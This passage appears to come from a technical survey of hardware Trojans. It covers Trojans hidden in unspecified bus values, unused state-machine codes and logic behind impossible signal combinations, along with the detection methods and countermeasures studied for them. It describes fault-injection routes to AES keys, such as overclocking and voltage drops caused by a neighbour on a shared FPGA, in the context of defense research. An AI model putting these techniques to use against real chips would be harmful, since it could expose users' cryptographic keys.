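|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXI4-Lite, 3 processors and 2 peripherals | 1,814 | 2,474 | 0.8–2.1% | 0.9–3.0% |
| AXI4-Lite, 4 processors and 6 peripherals | 3,071 | 4,247 | 0.5–1.2% | 0.4–1.7% |
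| Zynq, programmable logic only | 4,766 | 4,149 | 0.9% | 1.2% |

The Trojans didn't reduce the clock frequency. Their size stays about the same when the system grows, so they would take up an even smaller share of a large commercial chip. Fern and colleagues consider it impractical to add this much logic during manufacturing, so the Trojans would realistically come from designers, suppliers or design tools.

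The demonstration assumes an attacker powerful enough to control both the interconnect and a memory controller. It exposed only data that root moved with the DMA controller, not everything in root's memory. A team that still had Xilinx's original files could have used them as a good reference for checking the infected modules, because the difference is in the code itself and not hidden by an X. The attack is most credible when the infected interconnect comes from the supplier.

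Forcing all lines to 0 while VALID is 0 closes the channel by giving every idle cycle a specified value, but this takes hundreds of additional gates on a bus with 32-bit or 64-bit data and address lines. Earlier researchers who blanked data lines to prevent eavesdropping found that it noticeably reduced the bus's maximum speed. Blanking only the control signals that could mark hidden data adds less overhead. The receiver could then no longer tell hidden data from leftover values, which makes the channel much harder to use.

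Engineers can also add assertions instead of changing the hardware. For example, an assertion could require a control signal to hold its value from the last valid transfer until the next one begins. As with the UART rule, somebody has to write an assertion for each signal, and the clean design has to satisfy it.

### Signals that should have no effect

For each pair (x, C), Fern's method tests whether signal x can change an output while condition C makes x meaningless. This avoids having to choose a correct value for each idle signal. For the FIFO, the pairs include read_data with read_enable = 0 and write_data with write_enable = 0. The rationale is that a Trojan can change a meaningless signal arbitrarily, but this accomplishes nothing unless the signal eventually affects an output or a stored value.

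In a small example from Fern and colleagues, a two-bit output is 3 if x is greater than 2, and x + 1 otherwise. The values 0, 1, 2 and 3 for x produce 1, 2, 3 and 3. Although 2 and 3 produce the same output, the solver needs to find only one pair of values that produce different outputs, such as 0 and 1. If C holds and nothing blocks the output, a change in x can propagate, and an engineer should find out why.

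The solver in this version supports arithmetic and comparisons as well as logic, so it can work from the RTL without synthesis. The program traces each output back through the code and builds a formula for it. If the circuit stores x in a register first, the formula for the register's contents still includes x, so the method could analyze the UART controller, on which the combinational equivalence check had failed.

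Fern tried the method on the UART controller and on one of the small adding peripherals, each with and without a Trojan. In the adder, the Trojan took data from idle bus cycles and hid it in unused register bits, where software could read it later. In the UART controller, the Trojan let another infected component write to the controller's registers outside valid transfers to send data off the chip.

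| Design | Lines of RTL | Gates | Pairs tested | Outputs affected | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adder, clean | 614 | 839 | 4 | none | 0.61 s |
| Adder, infected | 616 | 877 | 4 | 1 | 0.69 s |
| UART, clean | 2,269 | 5,829 | 3 | none | 8.59 s |
| UART, infected | 2,273 | 5,836 | 3 | 6 | 8.63 s |

The method found both Trojans and raised no false alarms on the clean designs. For the adder, it flagged the two bus signals that the Trojan used and cleared the other two. The times include reading the code and building the formulas. They are short because the program stores repeated parts of the formulas and reuses them. Some of the UART formulas would have more than 10¹⁷ parts if written out in full. Still, the larger design has fewer than 6,000 gates, compared with more than 300,000 in the elliptic-curve processor, and Fern says the reliability of the open-source code reader is a limit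 on design size.

These results also depend on well-chosen pairs. The bus protocol states when each signal is meaningless, so Fern could list pairs for all the adder's inputs except the clock and reset. For a module with its own undocumented interface, there is no such source for the list. The check misses any Trojan that uses an unlisted signal, however thorough the solver is.

Clean designs may also let x through. Suppose a module connects the FIFO's read_data directly to an output and has a separate signal that indicates when other circuits should use it. The output then depends on read_data between reads, and the solver reports a difference whether or not the buffer contains a Trojan. The difference means that a Trojan in the buffer could leak data this way, but it isn't evidence that there is one.

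Fern and Cheng tried to reduce the manual work by deriving the conditions from existing assertions, as they had done for the FIFO. They applied this method to 17 bus signals in the AXI4-Lite adder, using ARM's 48 assertions. Their program took about four seconds to find 31 conditions under which a signal went unchecked, and the solver took another 1.4 seconds to sort them. On the clean design, the solver cleared 27 conditions and flagged four.

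Two of the four were false alarms, because the read data in this circuit normally changes one cycle before the signal that marks it as valid. The other two revealed a real vulnerability. The adder's read output still responded to the read address while the adder was held in reset, and a Trojan could have placed secrets in the unused bits of that output. When Fern and Cheng added a Trojan that let two infected components communicate through unused register bits, the analysis flagged the write signals the Trojan used. The analysis had cleared those signals in the design without the Trojan.

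Four warnings are easy to investigate, but a full chip has thousands of signals. The program examines only signals that some assertion checks, and it learns the conditions for its list from simulation, so it can miss any that the tests never reach. It also can't treat all unchecked behavior as suspicious. Fern and Cheng cite an earlier analysis of AHB, another ARM bus protocol, in which the rules covered very little of the behavior because the protocol deliberately leaves the rest to designers.

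### Following the secret

Information-flow checking starts from the secret instead of the meaningless signal. It asks whether the secret can influence an output at all, regardless of what the specification permits. For a secret s, other inputs i and an observable output o, the strictest form of the rule is

o(i, s₀) = o(i, s₁) for all i, s₀ and s₁.

A solver can check this with a miter built from two copies of the same design. Both copies start in the same state and receive the same inputs except for the secret. If their observable outputs ever differ, the secret has influenced them. In the infected FIFO, the outputs differ as soon as no read is in progress, and the solver finds the leak. The check doesn't require the correct value of read_data, a clean reference design or a list of idle signals.

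The strict rule rejects many useful circuits. In the four-bit module with the X assignment, the clean design combines data with the key when control is 01, so its output has to depend on the key. The output of any useful encryption circuit does too. Engineers therefore have to state which flows they permit. For the four-bit module, they could apply the rule only when control is 11. The clean RTL then passes if both copies use the same value for each X bit, and the version that outputs the key fails.

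A Trojan can exploit a flow that the rules permit. For example, if the rules allow the key to influence an encryption circuit's output at any time, a Trojan can output the plain key without breaking the rules. Engineers can reduce this risk by permitting the flow only when the result is ready. An equivalence or property check can then establish that the result is correct.

The Zynq example shows that the result also depends on the choice of observation point. The secret is the data that root copies between protected addresses. A rule that this data must never reach the small memory's controller fails even on the clean design, because the interconnect sends the data lines to both memories. A rule that the data must never influence what the small memory stores passes on the clean design and fails on the infected one, but it has to exclude transfers that root deliberately sends to the small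 memory.

Fern notes that by 2016 researchers had developed several ways to analyze information flow in hardware, and that a commercial tool was available, Cadence's JasperGold Security Path Verification app, which proves whether a path exists from one signal to another. She had no access to it, but suspected that engineers could express her pairs as rules for it. Information-flow checking requires engineers to name the secrets and the places where they may go, whereas checking her pairs requires them to know when each signal is meaningless. Naming the secret is easy for a cryptographic module with one key, but for a bus that carries every program's data, it is probably easier to start with the protocol's idle cycles.

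## State machines with unused states

A bus is idle in many cycles, so its unspecified values appear often. Unreachable register states should never appear, so they matter only if something other than the circuit's own logic changes a register.

### Five states in three bits

A state machine controls the order in which a circuit performs its steps. A register holds the code of the current state, and on each clock tick the next-state logic computes the next one. Five states need three bits, which give eight codes, so three codes are unused. With one input bit, the specification leaves the next state open for 3 × 2 = 6 combinations of unused code and input. Each combination has three free bits, so 2¹⁸ = 262,144 different next-state functions conform to the specification.

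Dai and Yavuz analyze such a machine in *A Symbolic Approach to Detecting Hardware Trojans Triggered by Don't Care Transitions*. The machine comes from a public design for the AES cipher, which encrypts data in several rounds and derives each round's key from the previous one. It waits in state 0 and then passes through states 1, 2, 3 and 4. Before state 4, the circuit sends four bytes of the old key through a substitution table, and in state 4 it computes the new round key from the results. State 4 is the protected state, which the machine should enter only from state 3.

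Call the bits of the current state n₂, n₁ and n₀, those of the next state N₂, N₁ and N₀, and the start signal g. If the unused codes are free, this compact logic is enough:

N₂ = n₁ AND n₀

N₁ = (n₁ AND NOT n₀) OR (NOT n₁ AND n₀)

N₀ = (n₁ AND NOT n₀) OR (NOT n₂ AND NOT n₀ AND g)

The logic mostly ignores n₂, so codes 5, 6 and 7 (101, 110 and 111) have the same successors as states 1, 2 and 3 (001, 010 and 011):

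```
reset --> 0 --> 1 --> 2 --> 3 --> [4] --> back to 0
                      ^     ^      ^
                      |     |      |
                      5     6      7
```

Code 7 now leads straight into the protected state, although nobody asked for that transition.

In the RTL of the AES design, all three unused codes return to state 0, but synthesis with Yosys and with Synopsys' Design Compiler changed these transitions. In the Yosys netlist, each unused code can lead directly to state 4. In the Design Compiler netlist, the unused codes can lead to state 2 and from there through state 3 to state 4.

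### How a machine enters an unused code

A laser pulse can flip a register bit. If it flips the top bit while the machine is in state 1, 001 becomes 101, or code 5. In the Yosys netlist, the machine can then go directly to state 4, skipping states 2 and 3 and their substitutions. Dai and Yavuz suggest that an attacker could recover the cipher key from the resulting weak round key, but they leave the cryptographic analysis to others. In the compact logic above, the same flip is harmless because code 5 leads to state 2, which is also the normal next state after state 1.

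The machine can also start in an unused code. If the reset doesn't reach the state register, the register may hold any of the eight codes after power-up.

Cheaper attacks disturb the clock or the supply voltage. *Security-Aware FSM Design Flow for Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities to Fault Attacks* (Nahiyan, Farahmandi and colleagues, 2018) studies attacks in which the clock ticks before some of the new bits have arrived, so those bits keep their old values while the others change. The attacker needs physical access, which is realistic for a stolen device or for a smart card that gets its clock and power from a malicious reader.

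The paper's main example is the seven-state controller of a circuit that computes SHA-256 hashes. The controller works correctly with a clock period above 2.25 nanoseconds. Between 2.05 and 2.25 nanoseconds, one state bit arrives too late, and between 1.70 and 2.05, two do. If the top bit is late when the machine moves from "Padding" (100) to "Block Process" (010), it stays at 1 and the machine enters 110 instead. That is the code for "Valid", the state in which the circuit outputs its result, so it outputs a hash it hasn't computed.

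In general, a timing fault during a transition from x to y can put the machine in state p only if

pᵢ = xᵢ or pᵢ = yᵢ for every bit i.

This condition explains why the choice of codes matters. One-hot encoding gives every state its own bit, which is 1 only in that state. The bit for "Valid" is 0 in both "Padding" and "Block Process", so a timing fault can't set it. But the machine uses only seven of the 128 possible seven-bit codes. If the bit for "Padding" changes to 0 and the 1 for "Block Process" arrives too late, the register holds seven 0s, which is an unused code. Whether the attacker then reaches "Valid" depends on which next state synthesis happened to choose for that code.

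### New paths into a protected state

Dunbar and Qu argue in *Designing Trusted Embedded Systems from Finite State Machines* (2014) that ordinary synthesis introduces security risks into state machines and can't guarantee a trustworthy circuit. Dai and Yavuz describe the paper's method as checking whether the original and synthesized machines differ in which states are reachable and which states lead to them. By this standard, the Yosys netlist is untrustworthy, because only state 3 leads to state 4 in the RTL, but codes 5, 6 and 7 can also lead to it in the netlist.

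Dunbar and Qu also proposed a modified flip-flop that prevents transitions from ordinary states to protected ones. Nahiyan and colleagues object that it doesn't prevent unauthorized transitions between protected states, and that it complicates timing, testing and equivalence checking.

To compare the two machines, engineers need a list of the netlist's transitions, including those from unused codes. Simulation from reset misses those because it never enters the unused codes. Nahiyan and colleagues use a technique called AVFSM, which they first published in 2016. AVFSM disconnects the state register and turns its outputs into free inputs. A circuit like a miter then compares the next state with a chosen target state. A test generator, a program that normally finds input patterns for testing manufactured chips, searches for combinations of current state and inputs that make the two match. Each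 combination it finds is a transition into the target state.

The test generator repeats this search many times, but may still miss some transitions. In the researchers' experiments, enough repetitions recovered the whole machine. A SAT solver could guarantee finding every transition by excluding each answer it has found and searching until it proves that none remain.

AVFSM then reports the percentage of transitions during which a timing fault could put the machine in a protected state, or in an unused code that leads to one. For the controller of another AES design, also with five states in three bits, the figure was 0% with one assignment of codes and 23% with another. Under the second assignment, the machine moves from 100 to 011 when encryption begins, and if the top bit changes late, it enters 111, the code for the final round. A simulated attack caused this fault and skipped the encryption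 rounds, which could expose the key. The same attack failed on the first assignment.

Ordinary binary codes were vulnerable in all five controllers. The researchers designed two safer ways to assign codes, one of which gives each protected state its own bit. Both removed the weakness from four controllers but not from the fifth, which belongs to a MIPS processor. In that controller, synthesis had created unused codes that led to protected states. Assigning codes to the used states cannot control what synthesis does with the unused codes.

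### Finding don't-care transitions without a clean reference

Dai and Yavuz don't need a trusted original, unlike Dunbar and Qu. They define a don't-care transition as one from an unreachable state to a reachable one, and look for Trojans triggered by such a transition.

One test Trojan sits in an IMA ADPCM audio compression circuit whose state machine has six states encoded in three bits. The Trojan is triggered when the state register holds 6 or 7. It then returns the machine to a used state and keeps the signal that marks valid output at 1 from then on. No input sequence brings the machine to 6 or 7, so an attacker has to inject a fault to trigger the Trojan, and a sequential equivalence check against the clean design would pass.

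The method translates the circuit into C++ and runs it with KLEE, a symbolic execution tool. KLEE treats inputs as unknowns instead of giving them values. At each branch in the program, it follows every direction that is possible and records the conditions that lead there. The analysis has three stages:

- **Forward analysis.** KLEE starts from reset and follows all input sequences for a set number of clock cycles. It records the states the machine enters and the outputs it produces.
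- **Trojan prediction.** KLEE runs a single cycle with the state register unknown as well, which reveals the transitions from unused codes. For each reachable state, the program compares arrivals from unused codes with arrivals from used ones. A difference in other registers makes the state suspicious, and a difference in the outputs counts as a detection.
- **Payload exploration.** KLEE starts from the suspicious states, with the changed registers, and runs for several more cycles. Any output behavior that didn't occur in the forward analysis counts as a detection.

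In the infected audio circuit, the prediction stage detects that the Trojan's register has a different value after the machine passes through state 6 or 7. The last stage then detects the false "valid" signal.

Dai and Yavuz tested the search for don't-care transitions on 12 state machines from public designs, each as RTL, as a Yosys netlist and as a Design Compiler netlist. The table gives the three results, in that order, for seven of the machines.

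| State machine | Reachable states found | Don't-care transitions | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES key preparation | 5 / 5 / 5 | 3 / 15 / 9 | 4 / 28 / 82 |
| IMA ADPCM | 6 / 6 / 6 | 2 / 12 / 12 | 1 / 63 / 324 |
| XTEA cipher | 15 / 15 / 15 | 241 / 241 / 241 | 5 / 390 / 469 |
| Bus-to-SPI bridge | 3 / 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 / 3 | 2 / 11 / 13 |
| First UART machine | 7 / 1 / 2 | 7 / 7 / 12 | 6 / 10 / 18 |
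| Test access controller | 16 / 16 / 14 | 0 / 0 / 28 | 3 / 257 / 48 |
| prep4 benchmark | 16 / 16 / 16 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 20 / 710 / 9 |

The XTEA machine has 241 unused state codes because it stores its 15 states in an eight-bit register. All the unused codes lead to the same state.

These times already reflect a shortcut in which KLEE abandons a path when it reaches a machine state already found. This made the RTL analysis almost seven times as fast on average. Because the shortcut ignores other registers, it could miss a state that the machine enters only under certain conditions, such as when a counter has a particular value. It found the same number of states as the full search wherever both finished.

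At RTL, all the reported don't-care transitions were real. Dai and Yavuz checked them against state diagrams from Intel's Quartus software, which could produce diagrams for nine of the 12 machines. They also report no false alarms for the netlists, but some of those results look doubtful. For the first UART machine, they found seven reachable states in the RTL but only one in the Yosys netlist. They suggest that synthesis optimizes some machines, but a UART can't work if its state machine never leaves the first state. The search probably stopped too early or tracked only some of the state bits.

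The Trojan tests used netlists of the audio circuit and a serial transmitter, with one Trojan attached to each don't-care transition. The prediction stage flagged every Trojan. On 18 netlists without Trojans, it raised no false alarms and took less than 20 seconds each time. It is fast because it covers only one cycle, but it requires the list of reachable states. The complete analysis took nine or ten minutes for the transmitter. For the audio circuit, it took nearly two hours on the Yosys netlist and 10 to 11 hours on the Design Compiler netlist.

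Ten of the 12 Trojans in the audio circuit used transitions that don't exist in its RTL, so an analysis of the RTL would not have covered them. Payload exploration can still run on the RTL if synthesis has preserved the states and the team trusts the manufacturer. Running it there made the complete analysis 1.6 to 1.9 times as fast, compared with 2.5 to 3.4 times in the 2021 preprint.

The detection rate is perfect, but Dai and Yavuz wrote all the Trojans themselves, because no design in the TrustHub collection had a Trojan of this kind. The method also doesn't detect a Trojan that uses an ordinary input sequence to move the machine into an unused code, because this makes the code reachable and the forward analysis would record the Trojan's behavior as normal.

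### Computing the reachable states

All these methods depend on knowing which states are reachable. For a small machine, a program can find them by repeated expansion. It starts with the reset state and keeps adding every state that one clock step can reach:

R₀ = {0}, and Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ together with all T(s, i) for s in Rₖ and any input i,

where T is the next-state function. For the AES machine, this gives {0}, {0, 1}, {0, 1, 2} and so on, until R₄ contains all five states. The next step adds nothing, so the set is complete.

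This stopping rule is safe only if s includes every register in the circuit. Suppose the machine stays in state 2 until a separate counter reaches 1,000. A program that lists only the machine's own states would find 0, 1 and 2, find no new state in the next step, and stop before the counter reaches 1,000. For machines without a known state diagram, Dai and Yavuz suggest increasing the number of cycles until the number of states stops growing, which has the same weakness.

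Including every register takes a lot of computation, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible settings. This is why ABC could not compute the exact set for the elliptic-curve processor.

An inductive invariant, as in sequential equivalence checking, removes the need for the list. For the AES machine, "the state is at most 4" is true at reset, and every clock step preserves it. The solver can't prove every true statement this way. Suppose a netlist sends code 6 to code 5. The machine never reaches 5 from reset, but the solver can't prove "the state is never 5" from that statement alone, because it allows code 6, which leads to 5 in one step. The proof succeeds once the engineer adds that the state is never 6 either, provided no other permitted code leads to 5 or 6.

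An invariant may also be too loose. In the AES machine's RTL, "the state is never 7" is inductive, but it still allows states 5 and 6.

For large circuits, programs often approximate the set of reachable states. One fast method records which values each bit can take, but not which combinations occur. In the AES machine, each of the three bits is 0 in some used state and 1 in another, so this method counts all eight codes as reachable, including the unused ones. A search that stops after a few cycles can instead miss reachable states. After three cycles, it has found states 0 to 3 but not state 4.

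Which error is worse depends on the use of the result:

| States counted as reachable | Equivalence check | Search for don't-care transitions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 (too few) | ignores state 4, so a wrong round key can pass | reports the normal step from 4 to 0 as a don't-care transition |
| 0 to 4 (correct) | covers normal operation | reports only transitions from 5, 6 and 7 |
| 0 to 7 (too many) | may report differences that can't occur in normal operation | misses the transitions from 5, 6 and 7 |

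In an equivalence check, as in Fern's test for dangerous X bits, counting too many states as reachable only causes false alarms, but counting too few can hide a real problem. In a search for don't-care transitions, counting too few causes false alarms and counting too many can hide a real problem. Dai and Yavuz computed the reachable states from a single path through the program instead of all paths, so the list was often too short, and the search raised false alarms in seven of 11 cases.

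### The states that a constraint leaves out

Engineers often give a checker a reachability constraint, such as "the state is at most 4", to remove false alarms. The constraint also removes from the check codes 5, 6 and 7, which a fault can produce.

In the AES machine, the RTL returns to state 0 from code 5, but the Yosys netlist can go to state 4. A combinational check without the constraint reports this difference, as long as the state registers in the two designs correspond. With the constraint, the netlist passes, and it also passes a sequential check. Both results are correct, because the designs differ only in states that an undisturbed chip cannot enter. If the designer had assigned X to the next state for the unused codes, even the unconstrained check would pass in consistency mode.

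A team can keep the constraint for the equivalence check and cover faults with a separate rule. For the AES machine, the rule could be

T(s, i) = 4 → s = 3, for all eight codes s and every input i.

This check must allow s to take any code, so it can't use reachability. A property checker that starts from reset would never reach codes 5 to 7, so it would prove the rule for the Yosys netlist. When s can take any code, the solver finds the path from 5 to 4 in a single step.

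The path that Dai and Yavuz found in the Design Compiler netlist doesn't break this rule, because it enters state 4 from state 3. But a machine that jumps from code 5 to state 2 may have skipped state 1. A stricter rule requires all unused codes to lead to state 0.

### Recovery transitions and their cost

The designer satisfies the stricter rule by specifying a recovery transition from every unused code to the reset state. This takes little hardware in the compact logic for the AES machine, where three of the four different AND terms need NOT n₂ as an extra input. Codes 5, 6 and 7 then all lead to state 0.

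Neither Nahiyan and colleagues nor Dai and Yavuz measured the overhead of recovery transitions alone. The closest figures are for a stronger safeguard by Nahiyan and colleagues, which adds a second state register and logic that resets the machine on any transition into a protected state from an unauthorized one. In the five designs, this safeguard took less than 1.5% of the total area and delayed the state machine by one clock cycle. Its area grows in proportion to the number of protected states. Recovery transitions need no second register, so their overhead is probably lower.

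The stronger safeguard also stops faults that recovery transitions can't, such as the one in the attack on the SHA-256 controller, where the machine jumps from one used state to another without passing through an unused code. Error-detecting codes are another option, but some words can pass the error check without belonging to any state. When the researchers stored the seven SHA-256 states in a seven-bit code with 16 valid words, there were nine such words. With codes of this type, four of the five controllers were still vulnerable, and the circuits were on average 55% larger than with the first of the researchers' own encodings.

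Recovering by returning to reset also aborts the machine's current task, so an attacker who can inject faults repeatedly can keep it from finishing. For a cipher, this is usually better than leaking the key, but it may not be acceptable for a controller that has to keep running.

Synthesis can remove recovery transitions that are written in the RTL. The RTL for the audio circuit sends both unused codes, 6 and 7, to the idle state, which gives two don't-care transitions. Both netlists have 12, one from each unused code to each of the six used states. The synthesis tools presumably recognized the state machine, treated 6 and 7 as unreachable and dropped the rule that sends them to idle. The AES machine lost its recovery transitions in the same way.

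A sequential equivalence check passes despite this loss, so the team has to check the netlist's transitions from the unused codes directly, either with the strict rule or with a combinational comparison that has no reachability constraint. Neither check prevents the kind of Trojan that Hu and colleagues built, which is hidden in fully specified logic behind signal combinations that can't occur.

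## The AES core with logic behind impossible conditions

The Trojans described so far use values that a specification leaves open, cycles that no rule covers, or register states that a constraint excludes. Hu and colleagues showed in 2017 that an attacker needs none of these. Their reference design defines every output for every input, and the altered circuit computes the same function.

In the paper's threat model, a company buys a module from an untrusted supplier as RTL, a netlist or a finished layout. The buyer can compare the module with a clean specification. The attacker wants the secret key, knows how the Trojan works, and can read the module's outputs and control its inputs, including the clock.

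### A secret behind two signals that are never both 1

The multiplexer used earlier to explain don't cares is enough to show the principle. Its output y is p OR q, where the terms p = s AND a and q = NOT s AND b are never both 1. The Trojan outputs a secret bit k in this impossible case and the normal result y in every other case:

y′ = (p AND q AND k) OR (NOT (p AND q) AND y).

Written out, p AND q is s AND a AND NOT s AND b, which is always 0. The expression therefore reduces to

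y′ = (0 AND k) OR (1 AND y) = y.

A miter of the two circuits computes p AND q AND (k XOR y). No input makes this 1, so the solver correctly proves the circuits equivalent.

Stricter treatment of X doesn't help, because neither circuit contains an X. Each circuit permits exactly one output value for each input, so checking for consistency gives the same result as checking for equality. With no X bits to check, Fern's test for dangerous X bits finds nothing. Her later method, which checks for meaningless signals that affect an output, doesn't flag k either, because k never affects y.

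In the AES version of the Trojan, the two signals each pass through a register before they select the output. Hu and colleagues found this version equivalent too in their formal comparison, which is correct for reachable states. A combinational check, however, treats register contents as free inputs, so it can set both registers to 1 and report a difference. An engineer who saw this mismatch would probably dismiss it as a false alarm and add a constraint that the two registers are never both 1. The constraint is true, but it would remove the only sign of the Trojan that the check can produce.

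Hu and colleagues also describe a Trojan based on an observability don't care. When s is 1, b has no effect on y, so a Trojan can replace b with the secret k. This condition occurs constantly during normal operation, and k travels through part of the circuit but never reaches the output. However, k affects how often some internal wires switch, so an attacker might be able to detect it in the chip's power consumption. Hu and colleagues suggest this use, but in their experiment they recovered a key only with a satisfiability Trojan.

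### Reading an AES key from a chip that runs too fast

The researchers added a satisfiability Trojan to a publicly available AES core and loaded the design onto an FPGA. Two signals in the last encryption round, which are never both 1, selected between the ciphertext and the key. At 100 MHz, the design's target frequency, the chip encrypted random data correctly.

An equivalence check assumes that every signal settles before the clock tick that stores it. A separate timing analysis confirms this up to a stated frequency. Above that frequency, registers can keep old values, as in the timing faults on state machines. Suppose p changes from 1 to 0 while q changes from 0 to 1. If only p is late, both registers hold 1 for one cycle, and the circuit outputs the key.

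An attacker can't see directly when this happens, but can count how often each output value appears. With random plaintexts, each of the 256 possible values of a ciphertext byte should appear about 0.39% of the time. The key byte is always the same, so it stands out if the Trojan outputs it often enough.

| Clock frequency | Values of one ciphertext byte | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MHz | almost evenly distributed | no faults |
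| 160 and 200 MHz | some values more frequent | slow paths in the AES logic fail |
| 220 and 240 MHz | the correct key value is by far the most frequent | one of the two signals is late |
| 260 MHz | more even again | both signals are late |

At 232 MHz, the most frequent value of each of the 16 bytes was the correct key byte. The attack also worked with other keys, but it was sensitive to the frequency.

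Fault attacks can also threaten AES chips without a Trojan, but they usually need faults at a particular point in the calculation. The attacker then has to work out the key from the damaged ciphertexts, whereas with the Trojan the attacker only has to count.

### What synthesis removes

Because k never affects the output, the Trojan is redundant logic, and a perfect optimizer would delete it. But finding all redundant logic is computationally very hard, so real synthesis tools remove only some of it.

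To measure how many Trojans get through, Hu and colleagues took 11 benchmark circuits with between 446 and 12,625 gates and used a SAT solver to find the don't cares at each gate. They then inserted 6,510 satisfiability Trojans and 3,631 observability Trojans, all of which passed an equivalence check, and optimized the infected circuits with several scripts and commands in ABC. The table gives totals over all 11 circuits.

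| ABC optimization | Satisfiability Trojans left | Observability Trojans left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,510 | 3,631 |
| resyn2 | 3,053 | 1,782 |
| resyn2rs | 1,425 | 1,696 |
| drwsat2 | 672 | 2,118 |
| dch | 1,112 | 3,609 |
| dch, higher effort | 1,101 | 2,193 |
| mfs2 | 4,121 | 1,913 |
| mfs2, higher effort | 0 | 621 |

The mfs2 command uses don't cares to optimize logic. At higher effort, it removed every satisfiability Trojan but left 17% of the observability Trojans. The largest circuit contained 372 of the 621 that remained.

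More optimization effort usually removed more Trojans. However, of the scripts resyn2, resyn2rs and drwsat2, which perform similar steps with increasing effort, drwsat2 left the most observability Trojans. The results also varied by circuit. In one circuit, drwsat2 left 564 of 566 satisfiability Trojans, while resyn2rs left 31. In another, drwsat2 left eight of 537, while resyn2rs left them all. Running several optimizations in succession would therefore probably remove more Trojans than running one.

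The researchers also tested one Trojan from the largest circuit with 14 combinations of tools and settings, including commercial tools. Four combinations removed it, including two FPGA flows that merged the modules before optimizing. With the module boundaries in place, the same tools kept the Trojan, presumably because they optimized each module separately and couldn't use the relationships between signals in different modules.

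Despite the zero in the table, mfs2 might not remove the Trojan from the AES core. In the benchmark tests, the two signals always fed the same gate, which makes their relationship easy for an optimizer to detect. Signals far apart in a circuit can also be mutually exclusive, and there are many more such pairs. The registers in the AES Trojan make detection even harder, because most optimizations analyze only the logic between one set of registers and the next.

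Redundancy removal is still an attractive defense because it needs no clean reference, list of secrets or knowledge of the Trojan, and it makes the circuit smaller. However, a buyer who receives a finished layout can't use it. It can also remove protection against faults, which is redundant logic too. Synthesis had already deleted the recovery transitions from the AES and audio state machines, and a more aggressive optimizer may delete more safeguards of this kind. A team that uses such an optimizer has to exempt its safeguards and check afterwards that they are still there.

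### A neighbor on the same FPGA

Overclocking a chip requires control of its clock, which usually means physical access. Mahmoud and colleagues removed this requirement in 2020. They considered an FPGA that two customers share in a data center. Each customer has a separate region of the chip. No wires connect the two regions, but both draw power from the same supply.

The attacker fills one region with circuits that switch rapidly and draw a lot of current. When they all run at once, the supply voltage drops across the chip and the victim's logic slows down. The clock keeps its normal frequency, but signals arrive late, as they do in an overclocked chip. The attacker then only has to observe the victim's ciphertexts, which often travel over public networks.

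The researchers tested this on a small Intel FPGA with an AES core that contained a Trojan of the same type. In one successful experiment, the key appeared in place of the ciphertext in 0.222% of encryptions. This was too rare to stand out in the counts for single bytes, so the researchers counted pairs of neighboring bytes, which have 65,536 possible values. In 100 runs of 4,096 encryptions each, the eight pairs that made up the key each appeared about eight times as often as expected by chance. With a much smaller attacking circuit, no value appeared more than about four times as often as expected by chance, and the most frequent values did not reveal the key.

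The attack worked only within a narrow range of circuit sizes. The attacker needed more than a quarter of the chip's logic, but a slightly larger attacking circuit made the whole board reset. The location of the attacker's region on the chip made little difference.

Mahmoud and colleagues also attacked a masked version of the AES substitution table. Masking combines secret values with random numbers so that power measurements don't reveal them, but it doesn't stop this Trojan, which sends the key straight to the output. The two signals that the researchers had found in this circuit settled in less than half a clock cycle, too early for a voltage drop to make them late, so the researchers had to add logic to slow them down. The attack therefore needs an impossible combination whose signals arrive close to the end of the clock cycle.

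In *X-Attack 2.0*, Mahmoud, Shokry and Lenders (2024) later demonstrated the attack on commercially available cloud FPGAs. They note that cloud FPGAs typically serve one customer at a time and that sharing a chip is still mostly a proposal. For now, the attack is mainly relevant to how providers should introduce sharing.

### Blocking or provoking the fault

A satisfiability Trojan is harmless as long as its impossible condition stays impossible, so a defender can guard against the fault rather than the Trojan. Mahmoud and colleagues added a chain of buffers to the victim's design that a signal takes about as long to cross as the slowest path in the AES core. If a signal doesn't cross the chain within one clock cycle, the circuit replaces the ciphertext with zeros. These additions used 2.84% as much logic as the AES core and didn't lower the clock frequency.

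The key never appeared at the output with any of the chains tested, which ranged from slightly faster to clearly slower than the slowest AES path. Some faulty ciphertexts did reach the output, and these might still help someone attempting an ordinary fault attack. The circuit should also respond to overclocking, since it only checks whether a signal arrives in time.

Other ways to detect faults have drawbacks:

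- **Comparing two copies of the core** roughly doubles the area. If both copies contain the Trojan, they may also output the key in the same cycle, and the comparison would then pass. A second core from another supplier would avoid this.
- **Lowering the clock frequency** gives signals more time, but it slows every calculation, and a deeper voltage drop can use up the extra time.
- **Measuring the voltage** requires a normal value to compare with, which is hard to establish while other customers start and stop their own circuits. The 2024 study presents a countermeasure that calibrates itself.

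A cloud provider can also restrict what customers load. In *Checking for Electrical Level Security Threats in Bitstreams for Multi-Tenant FPGAs*, Gnad, Rapp and colleagues examine the files that configure each region. They point out that attacks through a shared power supply are very hard to isolate, which is a good reason to stop them before loading. The obvious circuit to ban is the ring oscillator, a loop of gates that switches continuously, but engineers also use ring oscillators to test the reliability of chips. A ban would also miss other circuits that waste power in different ways. Mahmoud and colleagues list several, including some that run on an ordinary clock. Restrictions on customers also do nothing against an attacker with physical access to the device.

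Engineers can use the attack as a test through clock sweeping, in which they raise the clock frequency in small steps and record how the outputs change. Hu and colleagues expect this to activate their Trojan. A team that tests its own AES core knows the key, so it can search the faulty outputs for it. The steps have to be small because the key was clearly visible at 220 and 240 MHz but not at 200 or 260 MHz. The test needs a working chip or an FPGA prototype, and it is unlikely to reveal an observability Trojan, whose secret does not reach the output.

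### Why a search for unused logic fails

Many Trojan detectors look for logic that does nothing during tests, on the theory that an attacker has to keep the Trojan inactive until the product is in use. One of the first, Unused Circuit Identification (UCI), records signal values during simulation and looks for a signal t that depends on a signal s and equals s in every test. Replacing the logic between them with a wire would not change the test results, so UCI flags that logic.

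In 2011, Sturton, Hicks and colleagues showed in *Defeating UCI* that this rule, which Hicks had helped develop, is easy to evade. Their program built small circuits from a few types of gates and kept the 2,317 that had a hidden function UCI would miss. The smallest has only two gates and behaves like an AND gate in every test that doesn't trigger its hidden function. No signal inside it equals that AND gate's output, so UCI finds no two dependent signals that always match.

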